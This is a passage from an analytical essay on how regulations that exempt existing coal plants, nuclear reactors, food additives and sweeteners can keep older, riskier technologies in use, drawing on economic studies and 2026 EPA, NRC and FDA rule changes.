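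Lax enforcement let owners rebuild worn-out plants. According to court documents that Bialek and her colleagues cite, some of Duke Energy's exempt plants had deteriorated so badly by the late 1980s that they were often or always out of service. Companies would normally have scrapped them, but between 1988 and 2000 Duke replaced or redesigned parts of the boilers. This cost several times as much as the entire generating unit had originally, though inflation must account for some of the difference. Between 1999 and 2015, investigations and settlements ended the exemption for 275 boilers across the industry.

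### One old plant and its possible replacement

An example with invented numbers shows how the exemption can increase pollution. Suppose that for each megawatt-hour of electricity, an old coal plant costs $31 to run and emits 10 units of pollution. A new plant without a scrubber would cost $29, including construction, and emit 6 units. With a scrubber, it would cost $33 and emit 1 unit. Adding a scrubber to the old plant would raise its cost to $36. The company chooses the cheapest option the rules allow.

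| Who must have a scrubber | Old plant | New plant | What the company does | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $31 | $29 | Builds a new plant without a scrubber | 6 |
| New plants only | $31 | $33 | Keeps the old plant | 10 |
| All plants | $36 | $33 | Builds a new plant with a scrubber | 1 |

Applying the rule only to new plants causes the most pollution. The standard for new plants is the same in the last two rows, so the extra pollution comes from exempting old plants. Either dropping the rule or extending it to old plants would be better. Dropping it gives less pollution and cheaper electricity than the exemption does. Extending it costs $2 more per megawatt-hour than the exemption but removes nine-tenths of the pollution. Extending the rule costs $4 more than dropping it and avoids 5 more units of pollution, so it is the better choice if avoiding a unit is worth more than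 80 cents.

The result also depends on how much the old plant costs to run. If it cost $34, the company would replace it under all three rules, and the exemption would do no harm. If it cost $28, the company would keep it even with no rule, so the strict standard for new plants wouldn't be the reason it stayed open. A strict standard for new plants delays replacement only when the old plant costs between $29 and $33 to run.

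Wear may eventually push the old plant's costs above $33, and then the company will replace it with a clean one. A rule for new plants only can therefore reduce pollution in the long run. Suppose the plant produces the same amount every year and the company replaces it after four years. Over eight years the total is 44 units (four years at 10 and four at 1), compared with 48 without the rule. But if the old plant lasts another twenty years, the rule takes 36 years to break even. The senators who expected old plants to close on schedule were in effect assuming a short delay.

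### How the exemption affected old boilers

The most thorough study of the delay is by Bialek and her colleagues, who include Richard Revesz, a law professor and long-standing critic of the exemption. They assembled records on 1,238 coal boilers at 429 power plants between 1985 and 2017. For each year, they compared exempt boilers with those subject to New Source Review on whether they retired, how many hours they ran and how much sulphur dioxide they emitted. They controlled for each boiler's age and size, the sulphur in nearby coal, growth in electricity demand and the price of gas relative to coal. They also built a new dataset of state sulphur rules, because a strict state rule could remove much of the advantage of a federal exemption.

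Owners who gave up the exemption in order to upgrade probably had the most to gain from upgrading, which could distort the comparison. To avoid this, the researchers classified every boiler by its original status, even if it later lost the exemption.

The published version of *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) finds that the exemption lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 percent. It also finds that the exemption added about 1,150 hours of operation a year, equivalent to 48 days of running round the clock. The retirement figures imply that about 4 percent of these boilers would have retired each year without the exemption, compared with 1.6 percent with it. At those rates, 85 out of 100 exempt boilers would still be running after a decade, compared with 66 without the exemption.

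These figures replace the better-known ones from the 2022 working paper, which put the effect at 1.5 percentage points and about 787 hours. The working paper also estimated that exempt boilers would have emitted about a third less sulphur dioxide in 1998, and at most 70 percent less, if the 1977 rules had covered them. It valued the damage from that year's extra emissions, roughly 1.5 million tons, at $65 billion, which implies more than $40,000 a ton. The published paper puts the damage at up to $2.5 billion a year, about 96 percent less, and describes this figure as conservative. Its estimate of the effect on owners' behaviour is larger than the working paper's. The evidence that the exemption kept old boilers running is much firmer than any estimate of the resulting damage.

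The raw data show the opposite pattern, with exempt boilers running for fewer hours and being more likely to have retired, because they were older and smaller. The finding therefore depends on adjusting correctly for those differences. The researchers argue in the working paper that any remaining error probably makes the effect look too small, since newer boilers are more efficient and ought to outlast old ones. But when they used only boilers that started up between 1972 and 1994, which should be more alike, the effects were smaller, though in the same direction. The effects were also weaker in states with strict sulphur rules of their own, which supports the researchers' explanation because exempt boilers had less of a cost advantage there.

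Bushnell and Wolfram's earlier results are more mixed. They found that old plants were more likely to retire in areas with strict rules for new plants, the opposite of what we would expect if those rules kept old plants open. The expected effect appeared only when they looked at the wider region. A plant in a strict area was much less likely to close if the surrounding areas were strict too. One interpretation is that a company can close a plant in one county and build its replacement in another with easier rules, but not if the whole region is strict.

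Bushnell and Wolfram also tested the industry's complaint about major modifications. The National Coal Council had called New Source Review potentially the greatest barrier to making existing plants more efficient. The lawsuits of the late 1990s posed little risk to plants that already had scrubbers, so Bushnell and Wolfram compared these with plants that had none. They found some evidence that the plants without scrubbers cut their capital spending by more, little evidence that those plants changed their spending on operations and maintenance, and no evidence that they became less fuel-efficient.

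The evidence from other industries is weaker still. A 1999 study by Arik Levinson, summarised by Bialek and her colleagues, found no significant relationship between the exemption and the age of facilities in commercial printing and paint manufacturing. New-source bias may be strong for coal boilers because a scrubber makes up so much of the cost of a new boiler, and because owners can keep a boiler running for half a century.

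None of this quite establishes premise 2. Bialek and her colleagues calculate the extra pollution by comparing what happened with a world in which the 1977 rules covered every boiler. In the example, that is the difference between 10 units and 1. A critic who wants to relax the rules for new plants needs a comparison with a world without the strict rule, which is the difference between 10 and 6. The study shows that the exemption did harm, but not that the air would have been cleaner if Congress had never required scrubbers.

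The evidence on that comparison is much thinner. Bushnell and Wolfram report that a 1993 study by Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue, covering 1969 to 1983, found that stricter treatment of new plants raised the average age of plants. But the study found that the extra age had no significant effect on overall emissions. That is possible if the effects of dirtier old plants and cleaner new ones on emissions roughly cancel out. Strict rules for coal may also lead companies to build gas plants instead. The coal case is therefore stronger evidence for Huber's premise that strict rules for new technologies keep old ones in use than for his conclusion that total harm rises.

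### Reasons for exempting old plants

The most common defence of grandfathering is that pollution controls cost more to add to an old plant than to build into a new one. An engineer can design a new plant around its scrubber, while fitting one to an old plant may mean rebuilding part of it, and the owner then has fewer years to use it. Robert Stavins makes this point in *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (2006). Steven Shavell gives a more general version in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (2008). Suppose a factory has installed durable safety equipment that met the old standard, and slightly better equipment becomes available. It may make sense to require the better equipment in new factories even if replacing the old factory's equipment would cost more than the improvement is worth.

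This is a good reason to treat some old plants more gently, but it fits the coal case poorly. Many of the old boilers had no scrubber, so the improvement wasn't small. Companies can also comply by replacing a plant. In the example, if the rule covered old plants, the company would build a clean new one for $33 rather than spend $36 on a retrofit. The cost of retrofitting matters most for a plant that would otherwise run well for many more years.

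The argument for exempting old plants also weakens over time. Revesz and Jack Lienke point out in *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act* (The Regulatory Review, 2016) that the cost advantage of running an uncontrolled old plant shrinks as its equipment deteriorates and pollution controls become more cost-effective. They conclude that even if a temporary exemption makes sense, an indefinite one is particularly hard to defend on efficiency grounds.

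The fairness argument is that owners relied on the old law. A company that built a lawful plant in 1965 had borrowed money and signed contracts expecting to run it for decades. If Congress can make such a plant uneconomic at any time, investors will demand higher returns before they build anything. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986), Louis Kaplow replied to such arguments by treating a change in the law as one more business risk, like a fall in demand. If the government always shields investors from that risk, he argues, they have no reason to consider whether a product is harmful enough to be restricted later, and they will invest too much in harmful products.

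Whether or not Kaplow's reply is right, reliance can justify an exemption only for as long as the owner expected to use the plant. If he expected 30 years, the justification ends after 30 years. Any boiler that was running in 1977 and still running in 2018 had been in service for at least 41 years. Some owners also invested heavily in these boilers after 1977, when they knew what the law required of new ones.

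The third defence is that, politically, the choice in 1970 and 1977 was between a rule with an exemption and no rule at all. Bushnell and Wolfram note that an exemption gives existing owners less reason to oppose a new rule. The companies that will build future plants are poorly placed to object, since some may not exist yet. Revesz and Lienke discuss this defence as the claim that grandfathering is a necessary evil. It is hard to test because nobody knows what Congress would have passed without the exemption.

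Even if the exemption was necessary, Congress could have limited it to ten or twenty years, as the EU's AI Act gives models already on the market a grace period to comply. The senators expected most of the old plants to close within twenty years anyway, so they could have put a twenty-year limit in the law at little cost to the owners. Jonathan Nash and Revesz, in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation* (2007), accept that some relief for existing plants can be justified but object to relief that never ends.

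Revesz and his co-authors therefore want to tighten the rules for old plants. They share Huber's diagnosis but draw the opposite conclusion about which rule to change. *Grandfathering Coal* (2016), a published debate about Revesz and Lienke's book *Struggling for Air*, summarises their position. They blame the exemption for the Clean Air Act's failure to meet its health goals, and they see later efforts to regulate old plants, including President Obama's Clean Power Plan, as attempts to deal with the exemption's effects.

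Holding old plants to the standards for new ones can also raise emissions, especially if owners get long notice. McKinley (2025) studied American power plants whose owners expected stricter rules to take effect. An owner who thinks a plant will soon be worthless has little reason to preserve it, and so may run it harder in the meantime. McKinley estimates that this response raised annual carbon dioxide emissions and air pollution by 6.5 percent, at a social cost of more than $22 billion. A grace period for old plants would therefore work better with a limit on their emissions during that period.

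### Later rules that covered old plants

Defenders of the Clean Air Act can reply that New Source Review was never the only restriction on old plants. In 1990 Congress created a market in permits to emit sulphur dioxide. It covered the largest boilers first and almost all the others later, whatever their age. The owner of an old boiler could keep running it without a scrubber, but each ton of sulphur dioxide it emitted now had a price.

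A price on pollution can remove the bias towards old plants while leaving the exemption in place. Suppose the price in the example is 25 cents a unit. The old plant emits 10 units, so its cost rises from $31 to $33.50. The new plant with a scrubber emits 1 unit, so its cost rises from $33 to $33.25, and the company replaces the old plant. At 20 cents it would keep the old one. The actual price of a permit ranged from one cent to $860 a ton, so the pressure on old plants also varied widely.

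In this programme too, Congress won existing owners' support by giving them free permits. The number depended on how much fuel a plant had burned between 1985 and 1987. Owners kept receiving the permits even if they closed the plant, so the permits gave them no reason to keep it open. Under New Source Review, by contrast, an owner who replaces an exempt boiler loses the exemption. Legislators who need to compensate existing firms can avoid most of the delay by tying the compensation to the owner rather than to the old equipment.

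Stricter state and federal rules later reduced the harm. According to the 2022 working paper, the extra sulphur dioxide due to the exemption fell from about 1.5 million tons in 1998 to about 0.5 million in 2017. After 2010 the exemption no longer had a statistically significant effect on how many hours a boiler ran, although cheap natural gas had also changed the market by then. But the published study concludes that, despite all the later programmes, the exemption had strong harmful effects long after Congress passed it. By then, old plants had spent two or three decades under weaker rules than new ones.

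### New Source Review in 2026

New Source Review is still in force, but recent changes have made it easier to avoid. On 28 July 2026, a federal appeals court upheld an EPA policy from President Trump's first term on how to decide whether a change to a plant is a major modification. Guillén (2026), in *DC Circuit upholds Pruitt-era EPA air permitting policy*, reports that industry had long wanted the policy because the old rules discouraged upgrades, while environmental groups called it a loophole.

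*Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency*, a court opinion on FindLaw, explains the EPA's two-step test for whether a project at a plant needs a permit. The EPA first asks whether the project will significantly increase emissions and, if so, whether cuts elsewhere at the plant will offset the increase. The EPA used to count only a project's increases in the first step, but now it also subtracts the project's decreases. The opinion gives a hypothetical plant that makes three changes, which add 30 tons, add 60 tons and remove 25 tons, where an increase of 40 tons counts as significant. Under the old method, the second change would have gone on to the second step. Under the new one, the owner can treat the second and third changes as one project that adds 35 tons. The first change is also under the limit, so the plant can emit 65 more tons without a permit.

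The judges accepted that this could happen but thought other rules would limit it, because an owner who bundles unrelated changes can face enforcement. They did not decide whether particular projects might break the law, for instance by relying on emissions cuts that come too long after the increase.

The policy can also speed up replacement, as one of the projects before the court shows. The Tennessee Valley Authority has been building two gas turbines at its Cumberland coal plant without a New Source Review permit, because it counts the later closure of old units against the new emissions. Requiring a full permit for the turbines might have kept the old units open longer. But until the old units close, they can run alongside the turbines, and people living nearby may breathe more pollution than before.

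In May 2026 the EPA also proposed letting companies build the non-emitting parts of a plant before they have a permit, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *EPA Proposes Revisions to New Source Review Permit Regulations* (2026). A group of states objected, in comments from the California Attorney General, that this abandons a nearly fifty-year-old reading of the Clean Air Act. The rule was still a proposal when the law firm Bracewell (2026) reviewed it in late July.

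On 1 December Congress passed a large bill to speed up permits for pipelines, power lines and mines, and the president was expected to sign it. The bill mainly narrows environmental reviews and lawsuits over them. Its supporters said projects would still have to comply with the Clean Air Act (Plumer and Diaz, 2026, *Congress Passes Sweeping Bill to Speed Up Pipelines, Power Lines and Mines*).

The government tried levelling up for carbon dioxide but has now reversed course. A 2024 rule set carbon standards for existing coal plants and new gas plants. In September 2026 the EPA (2026) repealed most of it, including the standards for existing coal units and for coal units that undergo a large modification. On the same day it proposed repealing all remaining carbon standards for power plants. The agency estimated that the first repeal would save up to $310 billion, and it objected to the 2024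 rule partly because the rule would have made many power plants retire early. In the example, a rule for all plants cuts pollution from 10 units to 1 through early retirement.

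## Nuclear power compared with coal

Premise 2 is harder to test when the new technology brings a different kind of danger from the old one. Two coal boilers hurt people in the same way, so their risks are fairly easy to compare. But a coal plant's smoke shortens lives every year, while a reactor causes almost no air pollution but could spread radioactive material over a large area in an accident. Huber feared that regulators might be favouring the more dangerous of the two without knowing it.

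### The limits on each technology

The NRC lets a nuclear plant expose a member of the public to at most 100 millirem of radiation a year above the background level. According to *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026), the average American gets about 620 millirem a year from all natural and human-made sources, and a coast-to-coast flight exposes a passenger to 3.5. For about fifty years, American plants have also had to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", a principle known as ALARA. The ALARA objective for the dose from a plant's waste water is 3 millirem a year.

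The 100-millirem limit is not very strict. By the NRC's calculation, a person who received that dose every year would have a 20.35 percent chance of dying of cancer instead of 20 percent, which is one extra death for every 286 people. At 3 millirem a year, it would be one for every 9,500. The limit for workers is looser, at 5,000 millirem a year. The epidemiologist David Richardson told Pappas that receiving that much every year would add 20 percentage points to a worker's lifetime risk of cancer, whereas OSHA considers one death per 1,000 workers a significant risk. Actual doses are far below these limits, and the strict part of the American system has been the requirement to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA).

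Limits on accidents, such as the British thresholds of one in 10,000 and one in a million per plant-year, are separate.

The Clean Air Act, by contrast, limits emissions from new coal boilers per unit of heat, so it treats two boilers with the same emissions rate alike even if one stands next to a city. Coal also contains traces of uranium and thorium. McBride and colleagues calculated in 1978 that a coal plant's smoke typically gives the surrounding population a larger radiation dose than a reactor does in normal operation. But the NRC's dose limits don't apply to coal plants, because they don't need an NRC licence.

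The nuclear industry has a similar complaint about radiation from other sources. World Nuclear News' *New approach to very low radiation doses needed, says nuclear industry* (2026) reports that the World Nuclear Association objects to a "double standard", under which regulators control planned human-made exposures however small, but not the doses people get from food, flights and their surroundings. This double standard has little to do with novelty. Reactors have supplied electricity since the 1950s, so newness by itself no longer explains much about how regulators treat them.

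### What replaced Germany's reactors

After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, Germany closed eight of its seventeen reactors almost at once and later closed the rest. The closures are a good natural experiment because the government was responding to mass protests, not to a change in the cost of running the reactors.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, studied the ten reactors that closed by 2017. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly records of electricity production, demand, fuel prices and weather, and used it to predict how much each German power plant would have produced with and without the closures.

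Nuclear output was lower by an average of 53 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) a year. Hard coal supplied an extra 28.5 TWh, gas 8.3 and net imports 10.2, and lignite (brown coal) supplied most of the rest. The researchers estimate that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. They put the total cost at $12 billion a year, more than 70 percent of it from these deaths. The published version (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) uses data to 2019 and gives a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion, as *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) explains. Air pollution still accounts for most of the cost.

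In the working paper, hard coal accounted for about 80 percent of the extra deaths, which implies roughly 31 deaths per TWh of electricity. This covers deaths from sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and fine particles emitted by German power plants, but not deaths from mining accidents or climate change. For nuclear power, Jarvis and his colleagues put the costs of accidents and waste at $3 per megawatt-hour. Even if deaths made up all of those costs, at the study's value of $7.9 million each, there would be about 0.4 deaths per TWh, or about one-eightieth of the rate for coal.

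The estimate for coal is uncertain. When the researchers used readings from air-pollution monitors instead of reported emissions, the estimated damage from deaths fell from $8.7 billion to $4.3 billion a year. They call the two results remarkably consistent, which overstates their agreement, although the second method counted only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant. Coal would still be about 40 times as deadly as nuclear power on the lower figure. *Graveyard silence or calm before the storm?*, by the campaign group WePlanet, puts the death toll of the whole phase-out above 20,000, or about 25 deaths for each TWh of lost nuclear power. That estimate assumes that fossil fuels replaced all the lost power, whereas Jarvis and his colleagues found that imports replaced about a fifth.

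The closures may also have led Germany to build more wind and solar power. To account for this, the researchers assumed that without the phase-out Germany would have had 30 TWh a year less renewable power by the end of the period. This reduced their estimate of the phase-out's cost only from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion.

Closing reactors can also kill people without increasing pollution. Jarvis and his colleagues mention a study of Japan by Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), which found that electricity prices rose after the country shut down its reactors. People used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather.

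### Accidents worse than the average

An average can obscure a small chance of a severe accident. A country might run reactors for decades with few deaths and then have one accident that outweighs all the lives it saved by burning less coal. Jarvis and his colleagues therefore calculated how likely an accident would have to be to justify Germany's phase-out. They assumed that closing the reactors early would cost $250 billion over 21 years and that an accident would cost $750 billion, the highest estimate for Fukushima. The chance of such an accident in Germany during those years would have to be about one in three.

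They compare this with an estimated 50 percent chance of an accident at least as bad as Fukushima somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 percent of the world's reactors, so its proportional chance of such an accident over 21 years would be at most about 1 percent. Using the published range for the cost of the phase-out lowers the break-even chance to between 8 and 22 percent (treating a euro as a dollar), which is still at least eight times Germany's estimated chance.

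But this calculation assumes that no accident could be worse than Fukushima. With a 1 percent chance of an accident and the lowest published estimate of the phase-out's cost, the phase-out would break even if the average accident cost about $6 trillion, or eight times the top estimate for Fukushima. An accident with a 1 percent chance would have to kill about 2.3 million people to match 1,100 deaths a year for 21 years. It is hard to see how a reactor could kill that many, since it contains a limited amount of radioactive material and people can move away from it.

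Death counts also leave out much of what people fear from a nuclear accident. The money spent on Fukushima, for example, is mostly a cost to Japanese society that isn't reflected in the number of deaths. The monetary comparison includes this cost, and coal still does worse than nuclear power.

More than 81 percent of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out in a 2015 survey. Jarvis and his colleagues suggest that people notice a nuclear accident and know which plant to blame, while nobody can trace a particular death to a particular coal plant. Sunstein argues more broadly, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, that precaution gives no guidance when every option carries risks, because it forbids both the reactor and the coal plant that would replace it. It seems to give guidance only because people focus on some of the risks, often the unfamiliar ones, and overlook the others.

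### Would reactors be as safe under weaker rules?

Strict rules may explain nuclear power's low death rate, as they partly explain the good record of other new power plants. Chernobyl supports this explanation, because the reactor that exploded there lacked the kind of containment building that Western regulators require, and its fallout reached much of Germany.

Jarvis and his colleagues also estimated the benefit of closing Germany's reactors with the risks of accidents and waste valued at $30 per megawatt-hour, about ten times the usual estimate. The benefit rose from $0.2 billion a year to $2 billion, which is still below the lowest published estimate of the cost of closing them. This suggests that the reactors would have been worth keeping even if they were ten times as dangerous as usually estimated, though not by a wide margin. A regulator couldn't tell from this which safety rules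 to drop. Removing a containment building might raise the risk more than tenfold, while allowing slightly more radiation in waste water would hardly change it.

The stricter waste-water rule may prevent few deaths. Suppose 100,000 people near a plant each received 25 millirem a year instead of 3. By the NRC's figures, and assuming a 75-year lifetime, this would cause about one extra death a year. At the German rate, a 1,000-megawatt coal plant running 80 percent of the time would kill about 215 people a year. If the stricter rule kept that coal plant open for two extra days a year, it would cause more deaths than it prevented.

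The same coal plant could pass a test based only on individual risk. Averaged over Germany's roughly 80 million people, 215 deaths a year is an annual risk of about one in 370,000 per person, although people living nearby would face a higher risk. If the British nuclear limits apply to individual risk, that average falls between "unacceptable" and "broadly acceptable". A limit on individual risk can therefore allow a technology that does a little harm to many people.

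### The American proposals of 2026

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider ALARA and the scientific model behind it, known as *linear no-threshold*. The model assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, with no safe level. According to the order, relying on it had led to irrational results, such as requiring plants to protect people from radiation below natural levels.

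The NRC responded in July 2026 with a proposed rule that keeps the model but drops ALARA. It found no alternative model with enough scientific support. About 20 percent of Americans die of solid cancers anyway, so a few extra deaths from low doses are hard to detect. The agency also cites a 2020 analysis suggesting that, if there is a safe level, it is no higher than 1,000 millirem.

Under the proposal, a plant would not have to reduce public doses that were already below 25 millirem a year. Between 25 and 100 millirem, it could use a cost-benefit analysis to decide whether to reduce them further. The 100-millirem limit would stay, although a plant could apply for a higher one. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the proposal gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable cost for protecting workers. (A person-rem is 1,000 millirem received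 by one person, or the same total spread over several people.) By the NRC's cancer figures, $5,200 per person-rem is about $11 million per death avoided, more than the $7.9 million in the German study.

The NRC defends the change with an argument close to Huber's, that ALARA may do more harm than the radiation it prevents because it discourages the use of nuclear power. In 2021 the agency refused petitions to drop ALARA, saying that it required only reasonable measures. The agency now says that companies and inspectors often ignore the word "reasonable", and that many companies spend far more to avoid a given dose than the agency's own benchmark calls for. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, agrees, and told Pappas that in practice people drove doses as low as possible.

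Critics doubt that doses will stay low without ALARA. Amir Bahadori, a nuclear engineer at Kansas State University, says that plants currently keep public doses well below 25 millirem but may not continue to without pressure from the regulator. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists is particularly worried about the proposed changes to limits on radioactive emissions, according to ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026). The industry replies that companies have their own reasons to keep doses low, because work in areas with more radiation is slower and more expensive.

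Both sides may be exaggerating how much the rule would change. The NRC expects it to save the whole industry $9.53 million a year, while a single new plant can cost more than $30 billion. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expects little change at existing plants but thinks the rule will help companies designing new reactors, which don't know how much shielding ALARA will require. The agency did not quantify every such benefit, so the true saving may be larger, but it would have to be far larger to affect many decisions about whether to build.

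A second proposal, on reactor licensing, could matter more. Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) reports that it would give companies more flexibility over where they build, how they plan for emergencies and what work they can start early. It would also let the NRC renew licences for 40 years at a time instead of 20, which could eventually allow reactors to run for a century. Longer renewals would help keep coal and gas plants from replacing old reactors, but they might also delay the building of safer new reactors to replace them.

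The radiation rule could take effect in early 2027 if the NRC adopts it, according to ASNT, a professional society for materials testing. Nobody will know for some years whether either change leads companies to build more reactors.

The German study is about closing existing reactors, which limits what it shows about premise 2. Those reactors cost only about $10 per megawatt-hour to run, so their owners would have kept them running without the phase-out. A company considering a new reactor has to raise billions of dollars and wait years for any income, and relaxing the safety rules would remove only part of that burden. The new plant might also displace gas or solar power rather than coal, which would save fewer lives. The study shows that replacing nuclear power with coal kills people, but not how many new reactors strict rules have prevented or which plants would have closed if those reactors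 had been built.

### Steady deaths and rare catastrophes

Coal can be far more deadly than nuclear power, even though it never causes an accident like Fukushima, because it kills people every year. How far this reasoning extends depends on how many people the worst accident could kill. To match the 1,100 extra deaths a year in Germany on average, an accident that killed 10,000 people would need an 11 percent chance of happening each year, and one that killed a million would need a chance of about one in 900. The risk from Germany's reactors appears to be well below both levels, since the country's share of the estimated risk of an accident like Fukushima was at most about one in 2,000 a year, and Fukushima killed far fewer than a million people.

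An accident that killed everyone on Earth would need only a one in seven million chance each year to match those 1,100 deaths. Decades of experience with hundreds of reactors can show that the chance of a disaster is below one in 900 a year, but not that it is below one in seven million. The case for nuclear power over coal therefore depends on a limit to how bad a reactor accident can get, as well as on accidents being rare.

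## Food additives, chemicals and drugs

A country has at most a few hundred large power plants, but its shops and factories sell and use tens of thousands of ingredients, chemicals and medicines. No agency can study them all closely, so legislators have usually set a cutoff date. Products from before that date stay on sale, while later ones have to pass some kind of check.

Requiring approval only for new products can go wrong in two ways. The check may be so strict that it keeps out good new products, or the government may never review the old ones and so leave dangerous products on sale. A country can have either problem without the other, though critics often treat them as one. Relaxing the check doesn't remove a dangerous old product unless a better one then displaces it, and testing old products doesn't help a company that is waiting for a licence.

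### The 1958 line in American food law

Until 1958, the FDA had to prove that a food contained an ingredient that might injure people before it could take the food off the market. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Legal Aspects of the Food Additive Approval Process* (1997), the agency estimated in the early 1950s that manufacturers used about 700 chemicals in food, and it was confident in the safety of only 428. The Food Additives Amendment of 1958 moved the burden of proof to the manufacturer, who had to show a "reasonable certainty" that an additive would do no harm. In practice, the FDA usually limits people's daily intake to a hundredth of the highest dose that did not harm laboratory animals.

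Congress set a stricter rule for cancer, the *Delaney clause*, which forbids the FDA to treat an additive as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals. The agency can't approve such an additive even if the risk is tiny or people would otherwise eat something worse.

Older ingredients mostly escaped these requirements. Salt and vinegar don't count as additives because experts *generally recognize* them *as safe* (GRAS), and for anything in common use before 1 January 1958 the experts can rely on experience instead of tests. Another exemption covers ingredients that the government had already approved by September 1958, such as the nitrites in cured meat. The Delaney clause applies to neither group. The law is even more lenient about poisons that occur naturally in a food. The FDA has to show that a natural poison would "ordinarily" injure people, but only that an added one "may".

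The FDA has softened the clause by applying it to an additive as a whole, so a carcinogenic impurity doesn't automatically rule the additive out. It has accepted impurities with a lifetime cancer risk below one in a million. A court also told the FDA to reconsider its ban on the plastic bottles in Huber's example and said the agency could ignore trivial amounts of leaching. The FDA then approved the plastic with conditions.

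### Natural and synthetic carcinogens

The biochemist Bruce Ames and the cancer researcher Lois Gold argued that whether a chemical in food is natural or added has little to do with how dangerous it is. Plants make their own pesticides to fend off insects and fungi. In *Dietary Pesticides (99.99% All Natural)* (1990), Ames, Profet and Gold estimated that Americans eat about 1.5 grams of these natural pesticides a day, nearly 17,000 times the 0.09 milligrams of synthetic pesticide residues they eat. Researchers had tested only 52 of the natural pesticides for cancer in high-dose animal studies, and 27 of them caused it, roughly the same proportion as among synthetic chemicals.

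Those figures are weights, and weight is a poor guide to danger. The earlier paper *Ranking Possible Carcinogenic Hazards* (Ames, Magaw and Gold, 1987) accounted for potency by comparing a person's daily dose with the dose that gives cancer to half the test rodents, adjusted for body weight. Residues of DDT and its main breakdown product came to 0.0003 percent of the rodent dose. A can of diet cola sweetened with saccharin came to 0.06 percent, a raw mushroom to 0.1 percent and a large glass of wine to 4.7 percent.

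Ames himself distrusted the rodent tests, because enormous doses kill cells, and the surviving cells may pick up mutations as they divide to replace them. If he was right, about half of all chemicals will fail the test, whether natural or synthetic. The comparison is then an argument against banning synthetic chemicals on this evidence, and it doesn't show that mushrooms are dangerous or should be banned. The ranking also uses typical exposures, so it can understate the risk to a farm worker who is exposed to far more pesticide than the average shopper.

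*Carcinogens and Anticarcinogens in the Human Diet* (1996), a report by a committee of the US National Research Council, partly agreed with Ames and Gold. The committee thought that natural chemicals might well be a greater cancer concern than synthetic ones, but that most chemicals of either kind were probably present at levels too low to matter. It was more concerned about excess calories and fat.

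One defence of the line is that humans evolved alongside natural poisons and can cope with them. Ames and Gold replied that the body's defences are mostly general and work against synthetic poisons too. Coffee, potatoes and tomatoes are also recent additions to most people's diets. Long use is decent evidence that a food doesn't make people ill within a day, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't cause a cancer that appears thirty years later in one person in 10,000.

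### Saccharin, cyclamate and aspartame

Artificial sweeteners are the standard example of a product that a regulator could not compare with its substitutes. In 1969, a manufacturer's study found bladder tumours in eight of 240 rats that had eaten a mixture of cyclamate and saccharin, and the government banned cyclamate. The American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group critical of the ban, reports that the dose was equivalent to 350 cans of diet soda a day. TIME's *HEW Bans the Cyclamates* said most users would go back to sugar or to saccharin, which the same rats had also eaten.

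A medical board concluded that the benefits of cyclamates outweighed the possible harm for diabetics and obese people, and *Cyclamates* reports that the government then narrowed the ban to soft drinks. In 1970 the FDA extended it to all foods again.

In 1977 Canadian scientists reported that saccharin caused cancer in rats. The Delaney clause required a ban, even though saccharin was by then the only non-nutritive sweetener on the American market, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. The FDA could not consider whether people would eat more sugar instead, or how that would affect their weight and teeth. Havender writes in *Ruminations on a Rat* that many people sent angry letters and Congress voted for an eighteen-month moratorium on the ban. Congress kept renewing the moratorium for two decades. In 2000 a government programme took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens,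 because the tumours seemed to come from a process in rats that doesn't occur in people. Cyclamate stayed banned, even though an FDA committee had decided in the mid-1980s that it doesn't cause cancer by itself.

This is a good argument against the Delaney clause, because a rule that doesn't account for the size of a risk or the alternatives to it will lead to mistakes about products of any age. But it is a poor example of new-risk bias, because manufacturers had sold saccharin since the nineteenth century and cyclamate since the 1950s, and the FDA had treated both as generally recognized as safe. The new sweetener was aspartame, which the FDA approved in 1981 and allowed in soft drinks in 1983.

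### New ingredients that use the old exemption

Congress meant the GRAS exemption mainly for familiar foods, but companies now use it to introduce new ones. An ingredient can qualify through scientific evidence alone, and the company may decide for itself that experts would agree it is safe, without telling the FDA. The alternative is to petition the FDA to approve the ingredient as an additive. According to the Institute of Medicine, these petitions cost an average of about $20 million in research and development and nearly always ran past the legal deadline.

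Procter & Gamble used both routes for fat substitutes. It asked the FDA to approve olestra in 1987 and got approval in 1996. For caprenin, it hired a scientific federation to review the safety evidence, declared the ingredient GRAS and started selling it while the FDA was still reviewing its petition. Olestra may have deserved the closer look, since people could have eaten large amounts of it without digesting it, but the difference in treatment had nothing to do with which product was newer.

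Nobody knows how many ingredients have come in this way. Neltner and colleagues estimated in 2011 that companies had made about 1,000 such safety decisions without notifying the FDA. In August 2026 the agency proposed requiring companies to submit the basis for their conclusions, unless an exception applied (*Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, 2026). A company could still sell the ingredient without waiting for an answer. Officials stressed in October that the proposal keeps the exemption from advance approval (Sherman, *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments*, 2026).

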